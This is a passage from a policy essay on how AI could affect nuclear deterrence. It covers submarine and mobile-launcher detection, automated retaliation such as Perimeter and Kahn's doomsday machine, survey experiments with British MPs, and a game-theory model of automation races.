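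Elected leaders also have to answer to the public. AI Frontiers expects that a democratic leader who proposed to put AI in charge of nuclear decisions would face an outcry and soon lose power. It cites a finding that only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". That distrust could fade if machines built up a good record, but the need for accountability would remain, because voters can remove a president who launches without good cause but cannot punish a machine. They could blame the president for switching it on, but only as a general policy, not as a decision to kill millions of people on a particular day.

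Leaders may also be unwilling to give up the gravest decision they could face. AI Frontiers doubts that they would defer to an AI even on a Supreme Court nomination. It expects authoritarian rulers to be even less willing, and notes that in China the authority to launch rests with one man, the chairman of the Central Military Commission. No improvement in machine judgement would remove this motive, because it comes from a desire to keep power.

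Leaders have nevertheless given up part of this decision, as Eisenhower did through pre-delegation and the Soviet leadership did through Perimeter. They seem most reluctant to give it up when they expect to be alive to make it, so this motive may be weakest in the vulnerable states that have the most to gain from automation.

Other objections would no longer apply if machines became better judges than people. AI Frontiers points out that there is no data from nuclear wars to train a system on, and that an enemy could manipulate what the system sees. But the lack of data also makes it hard to prove that a machine has overcome these problems. Horowitz describes a "trust gap", a period in which people trust a technology less than its performance deserves. In nuclear command, that gap could last for many years after machines became the better judges.

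### Wars that nuclear weapons do not prevent

States fight for more than survival. Goldstein and Salib note that the United States' nuclear arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the United States' existence. They expect a country with a large lead in AI to win proxy wars against other nuclear powers. A country that fell behind could still defend its territory but would lose much of its ability to use force elsewhere.

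In conventional wars, where efficiency matters, a nuclear state has the same reasons to automate as any other. The United States has one of the most secure second-strike capabilities in the world, but it used AI to speed up its targeting in Iran. Secure retaliation is therefore a much stronger reason to keep humans in control of a nuclear launch than to keep them in control of drones or air defences.

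Nuclear weapons do not fully protect a state's own territory either. In June 2025, Ukraine's security services attacked Russian air bases with short-range drones hidden in cargo trucks nearby. Most of the bases housed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) treats the attack as part of a trend of adversaries becoming more willing to hit nuclear powers with conventional weapons.

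A stronger rival could also avoid any single act that would justify nuclear war. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a state that uses its lead in AI to demand one small concession after another while secretly sabotaging its opponent's industry. If this worked, a nuclear state could keep its arsenal and still lose most of its independence. The method is still risky, according to the essay, because nobody can predict which demand a leader will find intolerable.

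Fast conventional war may also affect nuclear command. Horowitz describes the fear that a state could lose too quickly for its leaders to make a considered nuclear decision. That fear could push them towards launch on warning or pre-delegation. He also argues in reply that nuclear war plans already assume the conventional war has gone badly. This argument is weaker where nuclear and conventional forces share command networks, since an attack on one may disable the other.

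### Finding submarines

The argument from secure retaliation fails for any state that loses its second-strike capability. Lalwani lists three ways an attacker could cause this: destroy all of the rival's weapons, cut them off from command, or intercept whatever the rival launches. AI might help an attacker do each of these.

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies depend mainly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint clues from thousands of sensors, which might include sonar, instruments that detect the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, and satellite radar that picks up a wake on the surface. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes large constellations of radar and laser satellites that would sweep the oceans, and underwater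 drones that would follow any submarines the satellites found.

Specialists in submarine detection are more sceptical. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. He found that only the use of AI to process passive sonar offers a real improvement in detection, and that this improvement is gradual. His finding conflicts with Pimpale's plan, which relies on satellites to find the submarines. Pimpale himself says that radar detects wakes only in certain conditions and that the lasers need clear weather to find a stationary submarine.

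Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that navies can use the same new sensors and underwater drones to protect submarines from whatever is hunting them. This suits Russia and China, whose submarines generally stay close to home. A navy can also deceive the hunter cheaply, for example by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

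Submarines have been vulnerable before, though. At times from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. The United States never came close to being able to destroy all the Soviet submarines, but the episode shows that one country's submarines can be much safer than another's.

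### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting and move between hiding places. AI is well suited to finding them because satellites and other sources probably supply more data than analysts can examine. Photographs from military parades could help train software to recognise the trucks.

In most public studies, the attacker bombards the whole area that a launcher could have reached since the last sighting. It therefore does not need the launcher's exact position, but a fresh sighting saves many warheads. After half an hour, a truck moving at 50 km/h could be anywhere within 25 kilometres, an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometres if it could drive in any direction. After ten minutes, the area would be only about 220 square kilometres. Doubling the truck's speed would quadruple either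 area. Winter-Levy accordingly lists faster driving among the cheap ways to protect launchers, along with decoys and netting over roads.

In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald argues that earlier scholars overestimated the danger to mobile missiles because they assumed that states would operate their launchers badly. He finds that simple operational changes are enough to protect the launchers today. The MIT thesis *Hide and Seek* estimates that tracking them with space-based radar would take at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and that inexpensive countermeasures could still defeat the system.

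These replies work best if the launchers have already left their bases. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that in peacetime most of an arsenal sits in known silos, ports, airfields and truck garrisons. Only a handful of submarines at sea would be hard to find. Horowitz, who argues that weapons are difficult to find, makes an exception for a complete surprise attack. A state can reduce this danger by keeping more of its launchers on the move at all times, at some expense. Even if it doesn't, an attacker that missed a single submarine could face as many as 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's figure.

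### Intercepting missiles and cutting communications

An attacker whose first strike missed a few weapons could try to intercept them after launch. Suppose the strike destroys 95 percent of a state's 300 warheads, and missile defences then stop 80 percent of the 15 that remain. Three would get through. Neither the strike nor the defences would be good enough alone, but together they might tempt a reckless government to attack.

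Missile defence is expensive and decoys are cheap. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, part of the expense is that it would take more than 1,600 interceptors in space to destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 reliably, because they have to cover the whole planet in case a missile comes from anywhere. Construction would take years, during which a rival could build more warheads. A desperate state could also deliver nuclear weapons by torpedo or smuggle them in.

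Cyberattacks are harder to assess. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground and could survive a direct hit, but the networks that carry orders may have flaws that AI could find. Winter-Levy thinks an attack on these networks might at least delay retaliation and give the attacker more time to hunt for surviving weapons. Rehearsing on the real network would risk discovery, and the defender might mistake the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack. Even a successful cyberattack would not guarantee the attacker's safety, because a British submarine commander could still act on the prime minister's letter of instructions.

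### Cheap mass production

Pimpale thinks a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive, and he expects AI to change that by the mid-2030s. His argument rests mainly on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender cannot keep up. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage.

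Pimpale uses the accounts of two American space companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show that such savings are possible. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 percent. Most of this is intellectual work that AI might do. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to making their products, including materials, parts and physical labour.

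These figures do not by themselves support a tenfold saving. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, the companies would still have to pay the remaining 31 to 51 percent, so their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to cut production costs by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale argues that parts would become cheaper too. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand. Specialised electronics may become cheaper in this way, but fuel and metal are less likely to.

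The ratio also reverses only if one side's costs fall much faster than the other's. China has its own AI industry and could also make its missiles and decoys more cheaply. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* therefore argues that the United States would probably fail to disarm China even with a lead in AI. It argues that states without an AI industry are in more danger, and that a nuclear arsenal protects them only temporarily.

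Lower costs would weaken some of the sceptics' arguments more than others. A radar system that costs $300 billion today would be affordable at $30 billion. But MacDonald mainly argues that simple countermeasures work, and making satellites cheaper would not help them see through a tunnel roof.

### How certain an attacker must be

A disarming strike has to succeed against many targets at once. If an attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 targets, the probability of destroying all of them is 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per target, it rises to 90 percent, which still leaves a one in ten chance of retaliation. The attacker could not test the whole operation in advance. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon, and whether he would risk the country on that claim.

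Strategists disagree about whether an attacker needs to destroy a rival's entire arsenal. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think a first strike would be pointless if even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal survived. US policy has long followed damage limitation instead, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. A government that believes its rival thinks this way will feel insecure well before its whole arsenal is in danger.

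AI may also make it harder for an attacker to be certain that a first strike would succeed. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts two views of AI's effect on deterrence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have argued that the prospect of a rival developing superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike. The analyst Edward Geist expects AI to become a "fog of war machine" that improves military deception, allowing deterrence to survive. If both sides use AI, a few convincing decoys may be enough to protect hidden forces, because the attacker has to see through every one.

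### Fast progress and fear

The evidence suggests that second-strike forces, especially those at sea, will survive for the next several years. Their survival in the 2030s is less certain, because forecasts of AI progress have been poor. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected that an algorithm would not be able to do mathematical research for about 45 years. By June 2026, Pimpale could already cite discoveries by OpenAI in mathematics and physics.

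Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than threatened states can adapt. Armed forces usually take years to test new technology and change their plans, which slows the attacker as well as the defender. A rival can see a missile shield being built and respond. But if the attacker uses AI to analyse intelligence that it already collects, the rival may see nothing. A government could then become vulnerable without knowing it, or wrongly believe that it was vulnerable.

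Either belief could change how a state commands its forces. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think frightened states might disperse their launchers, reduce radio contact with them and delegate launch authority to lower levels. Goldstein and Salib suggest that some might build systems that launch automatically unless someone sends a coded signal at regular intervals. Pimpale expects governments to rely more on launch on warning even before anyone has built the weapons he describes.

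In the illustrative model, such a change might require little evidence. Suppose a government raised its estimate of the yearly chance of a disarming attack from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000. If it thought automated retaliation would halve that chance, it would now have a reason to automate, even if the real danger had not changed.

A frightened government could also build decoys, move its launchers more often or send more submarines to sea. These measures would protect its weapons without giving machines any authority, and if MacDonald is right, some of them are cheap. Automation would appeal most to a government that noticed the danger too late for these measures, or that feared more for its leaders' survival than for its missiles.

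## Automated retaliation and the credibility of nuclear threats

A government may be sure that its nuclear weapons would survive an attack and still worry that its rivals do not expect it to use them. Automation might help with this problem too, because a machine set to fire on a fixed signal would do so without a further human decision. Even a state with a secure arsenal could therefore be tempted to automate retaliation to make its threats believable, a motive separate from fear of decapitation.

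### Why a rival may not believe a nuclear threat

Suppose one nuclear state attacks another and destroys half of its cities. The victim's threat to retaliate has failed to deter the attack. Launching its surviving missiles would not bring anyone back, and the attacker might respond by destroying the remaining cities. A leader who cared only about the people still alive would hold fire, and an attacker who foresaw this would have less to fear.

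Few governments would bet on such restraint, because a leader might retaliate out of anger or duty. Schwartz and Horowitz observe that nuclear weapons seem to deter major nuclear attacks on a country's own territory. Nuclear threats are harder to believe when the survival of the state making them is not at stake. The French president Charles de Gaulle questioned whether the United States would "trade New York for Paris". The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defence, and they argue that this is because other nuclear threats are so hard to believe. Sceptics cite the Kargil War of 1999, in which Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the result.

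A threat does not have to be very believable to work, though. Let *G* be what the target of a threat would gain by defying it, *L* what the target would lose in a nuclear war, and *q* the chance, in its leaders' minds, that defiance leads to such a war. The target does better to give in when

*q* > *G* / *L*.

If a nuclear war would do the target 200 times as much harm as complying, a probability *q* above 0.5 percent that the threat is carried out should be enough to make it comply. But *q* may be close to zero if the threatener's leader decides calmly after the target has defied him, because he would lose his own cities by carrying out the threat.

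### Leaving something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued that the chance of war needed to make a nuclear threat credible could come from events that nobody fully controls. He called this the threat that leaves something to chance. The threatener takes steps that might lead to nuclear war through a false alarm, an officer's panic or a misread move, without claiming that it would choose such a war. A small war in Europe, for example, could frighten the Soviet Union even if both sides meant to keep it small, because neither could be certain of doing so.

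A state cannot create this risk just by announcing it. Schelling jokes that a government cannot tell its enemy that it was 2 percent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today. The government has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping control, such as sending more troops or introducing a new kind of weapon. He compares this to two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the threat will not be believed, but rocking the boat is more persuasive.

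His purest example is an imaginary black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day, with a known probability of setting off a total war. The owner switches the box on and shows the Russians that it will run until they meet his demands and that he cannot stop it, so they no longer need to ask whether he would choose war.

The risk has to be small enough to give the enemy time to comply. At 1 percent a week, the chance of disaster reaches about 10 percent after ten weeks and 41 percent after a year. Schelling thought that a more automatic mechanism might be less dangerous, because the enemy would have less reason to prolong the crisis hoping that the mechanism's owner would lose his nerve.

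The box is designed for compellence, which means making an enemy do something or stop doing it. Deterrence, which means keeping an enemy from starting something, requires less. A deterrent threat can be one of certain disaster, because the disaster happens only if the enemy acts. Schelling's example is a driver who parks across a road, so that the other driver must decide whether to collide.

Schelling's other well-known image comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver can still steer. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automated launch system comes closer to this than any older method. Leaders have tried to bind themselves by making public threats, putting missiles on high alert or delegating authority to officers, but in each case somebody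 still has to choose to launch. A computer would take the consequences of a launch into account only if somebody had programmed it to.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, took this logic to its extreme in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). In passages reprinted in Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he imagines spending $10 billion on a device that can destroy all human life. It lies thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer and to hundreds of sensors across the United States, and goes off if five nuclear bombs explode on American soil. Kahn writes that, apart from possible coding errors, this would seem to be the ideal way to deter an attack.

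Kahn then extends the idea to lesser offences with the "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine". The United States would write a detailed criminal code listing everything the Soviet Union was forbidden to do, and feed the computer enough news to detect violations. The Soviet Union would hurry to publish its own code. Kahn points out that the two codes would almost certainly conflict, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side to build a doomsday machine.

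Kahn was attacking this way of thinking, although critics often took him for an advocate. He thought many people would consider building the machine the most provocative thing a country could do short of attacking, and some would think it worse than an attack. He also thought that even a machine that maximized the chance of successful deterrence would be unacceptable, because deterrence might still fail, and a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". He expected most leaders to prefer a large risk of surprise attack, or even something close to surrender, to building the machine.

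None of this depends on the computer making mistakes, except for the coding errors that Kahn put aside at the start. Even a flawless machine would provoke the rival and leave no room for a human decision after deterrence had failed.

Real automated retaliation resembles Kahn's "Homicide Pact Machine", which would destroy only the two countries at war. Kahn thought it had many of the doomsday machine's drawbacks in a milder form. He predicted that neither superpower would build a doomsday machine, partly because both were fairly content with the world as it was. A state that wanted to overturn existing borders might find an automatic threat more useful.

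### How Perimeter worked

In the 1970s, Soviet designers began work on Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand. The nuclear command specialist Bruce Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated it, and US officials confirmed important details. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a system that did nothing until the general staff, the top of the Soviet military, activated it in a crisis by sending a message to a radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that unlocked the missiles, and it allowed the bunker to operate independently.

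Once active, the system looked for signs of a nuclear attack. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors. If the sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, the system checked whether it still had a link to the leadership. If it did, the leaders could decide whether to launch. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead, and authority to launch passed to a small crew in a protected bunker.

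The launch order, with unlock codes, would then go out through a buried low-frequency antenna to rockets carrying radio transmitters as far as 600 miles away. These rockets would launch automatically and fly over the Soviet missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting orders that fired the nuclear missiles. The missiles, even those on trucks, would launch without any action by their crews.

The Soviet Union tested most of this sequence on 13 November 1984. The radio station sent its order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order. A large SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan then launched from its silo and flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. The system was "partially automatic" and entered service in 1985, according to a West Hawaii Today (2012) column about Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on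 it.

Sources disagree about how much the bunker crew decided. David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a history of the system, explains in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race* that Soviet leaders had second thoughts about a fully automatic design and built a semi-automatic one, which left the decision to three duty officers in a globe-shaped concrete bunker. Blair also mentions a small team, but says it carries out only "certain mechanical procedures" while the rest runs automatically. Some press reports omit the crew altogether. The Moscow Times (2020), for example, cites reports of a system that "would automatically trigger" missile launches.

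The accounts by Hoffman and Blair conflict less than they appear to. Both put people between the sensors and the command rockets, so a launch needed human action at that last step. They differ over whether the crew had permission to refuse. Officers ordered to follow a checklist could still have disobeyed, but a state that wanted them to use their judgement would have trained them to do so. On either account, Perimeter counts as automated retaliation because the crew needed no new order from the leadership.

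The United States prepared for the same danger through pre-delegation, which the Soviet Union rejected, according to Blair (2014). The American conditions were similar to Perimeter's: loss of contact with national leaders and signs of nuclear explosions at home. In 1993, Blair called this the American version of the doomsday machine, with fewer gadgets and more people holding the authority.

Perimeter probably remained in use after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates an interview report that attributes the claim that the system "has been modernized" to Viktor Yesin, who led the main staff of Russia's strategic missile forces in the mid-1990s. The reports do not make clear whether the modern version still needs a crew.

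### The proposal for an American version

Two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), made the best-known case for copying the idea. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* argues that new weapons are leaving the president too little time. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles later cut this to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might not be seen until they had destroyed part of the command system.

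They consider several responses. The United States could put its missiles on trucks and trains so that it could absorb a first strike, or it could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. It could also place fast weapons of its own near Russia and China, in the hope that shared danger would lead them to negotiate. The remaining option is an AI system for nuclear command. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack, and the AI would detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the launch.

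The American system would need less evidence of an attack than the Soviet system, Perimeter, although *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) notes "eerie similarities" between them. Perimeter required both nuclear explosions and a dead communications link. The American system would assess weapons that were still on their way, so it could launch because of a false alarm alone. Suppose, purely for illustration, that in a severe crisis a false report of explosions and an accidental failure of the link to the leaders each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening. If these faults are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000, so a system that needs only one false report is a hundred times more likely to launch by mistake. The real gap would be smaller, because one accident could cause both faults in Perimeter, and the American system could compare data from several kinds of sensor before it acted.

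Lowther and McGiffin were tentative, writing that AI has numerous failures, that a system for nuclear war cannot learn by repetition as a Go-playing program does, and that AI would relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree". They ended without choosing an option. Their main claim was that the existing modernisation plans did not deal with shrinking decision time.

The weapons analyst Luke O'Brien (2019) denies in *Whither Skynet?* that warning time is shrinking. He points out that Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicle, the Avangard, is slower over a long flight than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it would give a president more warning. Defenders would not know exactly where the warheads would land, but they would probably know how many were coming. The Poseidon torpedo could hit coastal cities but not Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, the headquarters of US nuclear command. Submarines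 off the coast could fire cruise missiles at Washington with little warning, but they could also do that during the Cold War. O'Brien thinks Russia built most of these weapons to get past American missile defences.

O'Brien also doubted that a machine could understand a nuclear crisis. Both players in Go can see every stone, but in a crisis an enemy would feed false information to the sensors, and fighting would soon destroy some of them along with some communications links. A system that reacted to every gap in its data would be dangerous, while one that ignored the gaps might fail to retaliate. This objection would weaken if machines became better than people at working with missing and false data.

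O'Brien's remaining arguments would apply however well an automated system worked. He argues that the United States could protect its ability to retaliate with mobile command posts, submarine commanders carrying letters of instruction, or a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air to stay up longer. If these work, an automated system adds little security. He also insists that a person must answer for a decision to kill millions, and a computer cannot be held accountable.

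Lowther and McGiffin's proposal addresses a different problem from Schelling's. They wanted to ensure that the United States could retaliate, and there was little doubt that it would want to. Their proposal therefore doesn't provide evidence on whether automation makes a doubtful threat more believable.

### An experiment with British citizens and MPs

No state has openly used an automated launch system to get its way in a crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore tested the idea with survey experiments in Britain, which has nuclear weapons and leads the NATO force in Estonia. Their scenario is set in 2030, five years after the end of the war in Ukraine. Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, which has invaded Estonia. He warns NATO not to attack Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft, and adds that Russian radar and satellites could detect such an attack.

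This warning does not mention nuclear weapons. After answering questions about it, participants read a second version in which Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. In one form of the threat, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, an AI system would make it, launching automatically once Russia's early-warning systems detected missiles or strike aircraft. Participants also learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on.

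The first study, in September 2023, had 800 British participants, and about half read each version of the explicit threat. Automation raised the average perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by about 12 percentage points. It also made people more cautious, with 20 percent strongly opposed to crossing Putin's red line when a computer would decide, compared with 11 percent when Putin would.

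This study may have favoured automation by including a sentence stressing that a computer, "rather than Putin", would decide. A real system might well include an override. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence and the matching one about Putin for a second study of about 1,060 citizens in February 2024. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to cross the red line was no longer statistically significant.

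The third study, in October 2024, tested 117 members of Parliament. It used the milder wording, and because the sample was so small, each MP read both forms of the explicit threat, in random order. Their average estimates of the chance of Russian nuclear use were nearly the same, at 38.5 percent if Putin controlled the launch and 39.1 percent if a computer did. Even so, the share willing to cross the red line was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated, a difference of ten or eleven MPs.

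The size of this effect depends on the measure. Compared with the original vague warning, the automated threat reduced the share of MPs willing to cross the line by 13 percentage points, and automation seems to account for most of that. On the full seven-point scale of support, however, automation accounts for only about a third of the change (0.18 points out of 0.56), and most of the rest comes from making the nuclear threat explicit. Automation may have moved a few MPs near the middle of the scale from willing to unwilling without changing most opinions much.

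Another odd result is that MPs became more willing to back down without becoming more convinced that Russia would fire. Schelling's logic predicts that the target gives in because it now thinks the threatener will act. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less certain of their estimates for a machine, with which nobody can bargain, and chose to avoid the worst outcome. Another possibility is that an unprecedented automated threat would give politicians a better excuse to offer voters for backing down.

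Fear of accidents may have contributed to the result among the public. In the first study, automation raised by more than 13 percentage points the perceived chance that Russia would fire by mistake even if NATO respected the red line. Among MPs, the perceived chance was 28.2 percent with automation and 26.3 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Greater fear of accidents might make Russia reluctant to build such a system, but it might also make Russia's threat more effective, since a target that fears an accident has another reason to end the crisis.

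Threats of this kind harm the state that makes them. After an explicit threat, the public saw Russia as more dangerous, was more willing to increase military spending significantly and was less supportive of nuclear disarmament than after the vague warning. The automated threat did not make these reactions significantly worse than the human-controlled one, perhaps because alarm was already high. A leader choosing between two explicit threats would therefore provoke little extra backlash by choosing the automated one. However, leaders usually prefer vague threats, and a leader who moved from a vague threat to an automated one would face the full backlash. Most of the harm would come later, as the target rearmed.

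These experiments show that automation can change what people say about a hypothetical war. In a real crisis, MPs would have advisers and allies to consult and days to debate. The studies also cover only one country and one kind of threat, made to keep conquered territory. They provide little evidence on whether automation strengthens the threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack, a threat most people already believe.

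### Whether a rival would believe that the system was on

The participants knew from the scenario that Russia's system was real and active. A real rival would have to find this out for itself, and an active launch program looks the same from outside as one that is switched off. In a game of chicken, by contrast, a driver can see the other driver throw away the steering wheel.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, accept that this is a serious difficulty. A state is very unlikely to show an enemy its source code, because the enemy might find a weakness in it. If automation makes threats more effective, a state also has a reason to claim a system it does not have, since a successful bluff brings the benefit without the danger. Rivals will also doubt that a leader who guards his own power would hand such a decision to a computer.

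Even inspecting the code would do little to convince a rival that retaliation was automatic, because the rival would also need to know that this program controlled the missiles and that nobody would change it afterwards. The owner could demonstrate the system in public and disable it with a software update an hour later, or keep a hidden command to cancel a launch. Rivals have good reason to expect such deception, because it would let a government frighten them without having to carry out its threat. More reliable AI would not solve this problem, because the doubt concerns the owner's honesty.

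Testing in the open may not help either. US intelligence tracked the missiles in the 1984 Perimeter exercise, but the exercise looked like an ordinary test, and analysts could not see what had ordered the launch.

A state's leader can make its claim to have automated retaliation more convincing by announcing the system publicly, which puts his reputation at risk. North Korea went further in 2022 by writing automatic retaliation into law. The rival's spies may also confirm the claim. Schwartz and Horowitz think rivals would find it more plausible from a government that is losing a war or distrusts its own army. None of this proves that the system is on at a given moment.

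Proof may be unnecessary, because a target can be deterred by a mere possibility. Let *s* be the chance, in the target's view, that the system is on, *m* the chance that an active system fires when the target crosses the line, and *h* the chance that a human leader would. The overall chance of nuclear use is then

*q* = *s* × *m* + (1 − *s*) × *h*.

Automation adds most to the credibility of threats that the target would otherwise doubt. Suppose the target thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the system is on, and a 90 percent chance that it would fire if so. If the target puts the chance that humans would carry out the threat at 1 percent, the possibility of automation raises the overall chance to about 19 percent. If it puts the chance of human use at 38.5 percent, as the British MPs did on average, the overall chance rises to about 49 percent.

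The MPs' answers do not fit this calculation well. They had read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, which should have put *s* close to 1, yet their estimate hardly changed. Presumably they doubted that Putin would leave the decision to a computer, or that the computer would fire. If an unqualified statement in a survey did not convince them, a disputed intelligence report might be even less convincing.

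Secrecy can also make the system more dangerous. A state might switch it on without being believed, or widen the list of actions that trigger it without telling anyone. A rival could then trigger retaliation because it thought the threat was a bluff or did not know that an action was on the list.

A rival that believed in the system might try to disable it. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games run by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which many players who knew of a flaw in an opponent's nuclear command network chose to exploit it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with such a cyber weapon launched a nuclear attack. An automatic launch system would be a tempting target, and its owner could not be sure that it still worked as promised.

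### Ending a crisis after the commitment

Automating retaliation makes a threat credible by removing a government's choices, but the government may need those choices to end the crisis. In the Estonian scenario, suppose that Russia and NATO agree on a ceasefire after two days of talks, but one NATO aircraft attacks a Russian column before the ceasefire order reaches every unit. A human leader could accept an apology, but an automated system that followed its instructions correctly would launch, leading to a war that neither government wants.

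Russia could keep a command that switches the automated retaliation system off. But if NATO knew about the command, it could expect Putin to use it once NATO defied the threat, so the threat would be no more credible than it was without the system. An automatic threat that expires after a week has a similar weakness, because NATO can wait for it to expire. The more easily the owner can cancel a commitment, the less it adds to the threat's credibility.

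A partial solution is to have a launch go ahead unless the leader stops it. This might deter a rival that expected confusion or broken communications to prevent retaliation. It would add little credibility if the leader were calm and able to communicate, because someone unwilling to order a nuclear launch would probably be willing to cancel one.

Schelling's small, repeated risk leaves more room for negotiation, since each day without a disaster is another chance to settle. But his box stops only when the enemy meets the owner's demands, so the owner cannot accept half of them. The owner also has to write the demands precisely enough for a machine to detect when the enemy has met them. Detecting a missile launch is fairly simple, but the dispute could itself be about whether an army has "withdrawn" from a contested province.

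The danger grows if the rival also commits itself. In a game of chicken, throwing away the steering wheel works only for the first driver to do it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that target states could blunt nuclear threats by publicly declaring that they will not back down, though they note the risk of escalation. If that declaration binds NATO and the machine binds Russia, neither side can back down. Each government would also have a reason to commit itself early in a crisis, before learning what the other was willing to concede.

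Better machine judgement would not remove this dilemma. A system with good judgement might recognise that a single aircraft had attacked by mistake, or that a nuclear launch over Estonia would be a catastrophe for Russia too, and not fire. NATO could then rely on its restraint, as it might rely on a sensible human leader's, so the threat would be no more believable than before. A state that automates to gain credibility therefore needs a machine that will carry out an order even when anyone with good judgement would refuse.

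## Competition in speed and unintended escalation

A government that does not want to automate its threats may still let machines make decisions because it expects its rival to do so. Its best choice depends on what a state gains by automating alone and what happens to a state that remains slower than its rival.

### A game with two choices

In this model, two rival states each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to keep humans in command or to automate. If both keep humans in command, each scores 3 (higher is better). If both automate, neither is faster and their wars become harder to control, so each scores 1. The table gives three possibilities for when only one automates.

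| If only one state automates | Scores if the rival keeps humans | Scores if the rival automates | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It scores 4, the other 0 | Keep 3, automate 4 | Keep 0, automate 1 | Automate |
| It scores 2, the other 0 | Keep 3, automate 2 | Keep 0, automate 1 | Do what the rival does |
| It scores 2, the other 2 | Keep 3, automate 2 | Keep 2, automate 1 | Keep humans |

If only one state automates, it scores 4 and its rival scores 0, so automating is better whatever the rival does. Both states therefore automate and score 1 each, although each would score 3 if neither automated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither government would choose differently even if it forecast the outcome perfectly.

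Each state scores 3 if both keep humans in command and 1 if both automate. If only one automates, it scores 2, which is worse than if both had kept humans, and the slower side scores 0. Let *p* be the probability a government assigns to its rival keeping humans. Its expected score is 3*p* if it keeps humans and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, if it automates, so keeping humans is better when *p* is above one half. Two governments that both want human command can still automate if each sees only a 40 percent chance that the other will keep humans.

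With values of 2 and 2, where the ability to retaliate protects the slower side, keeping humans in control is always better. The state therefore does not need to trust its rival, or even know what its rival is doing.

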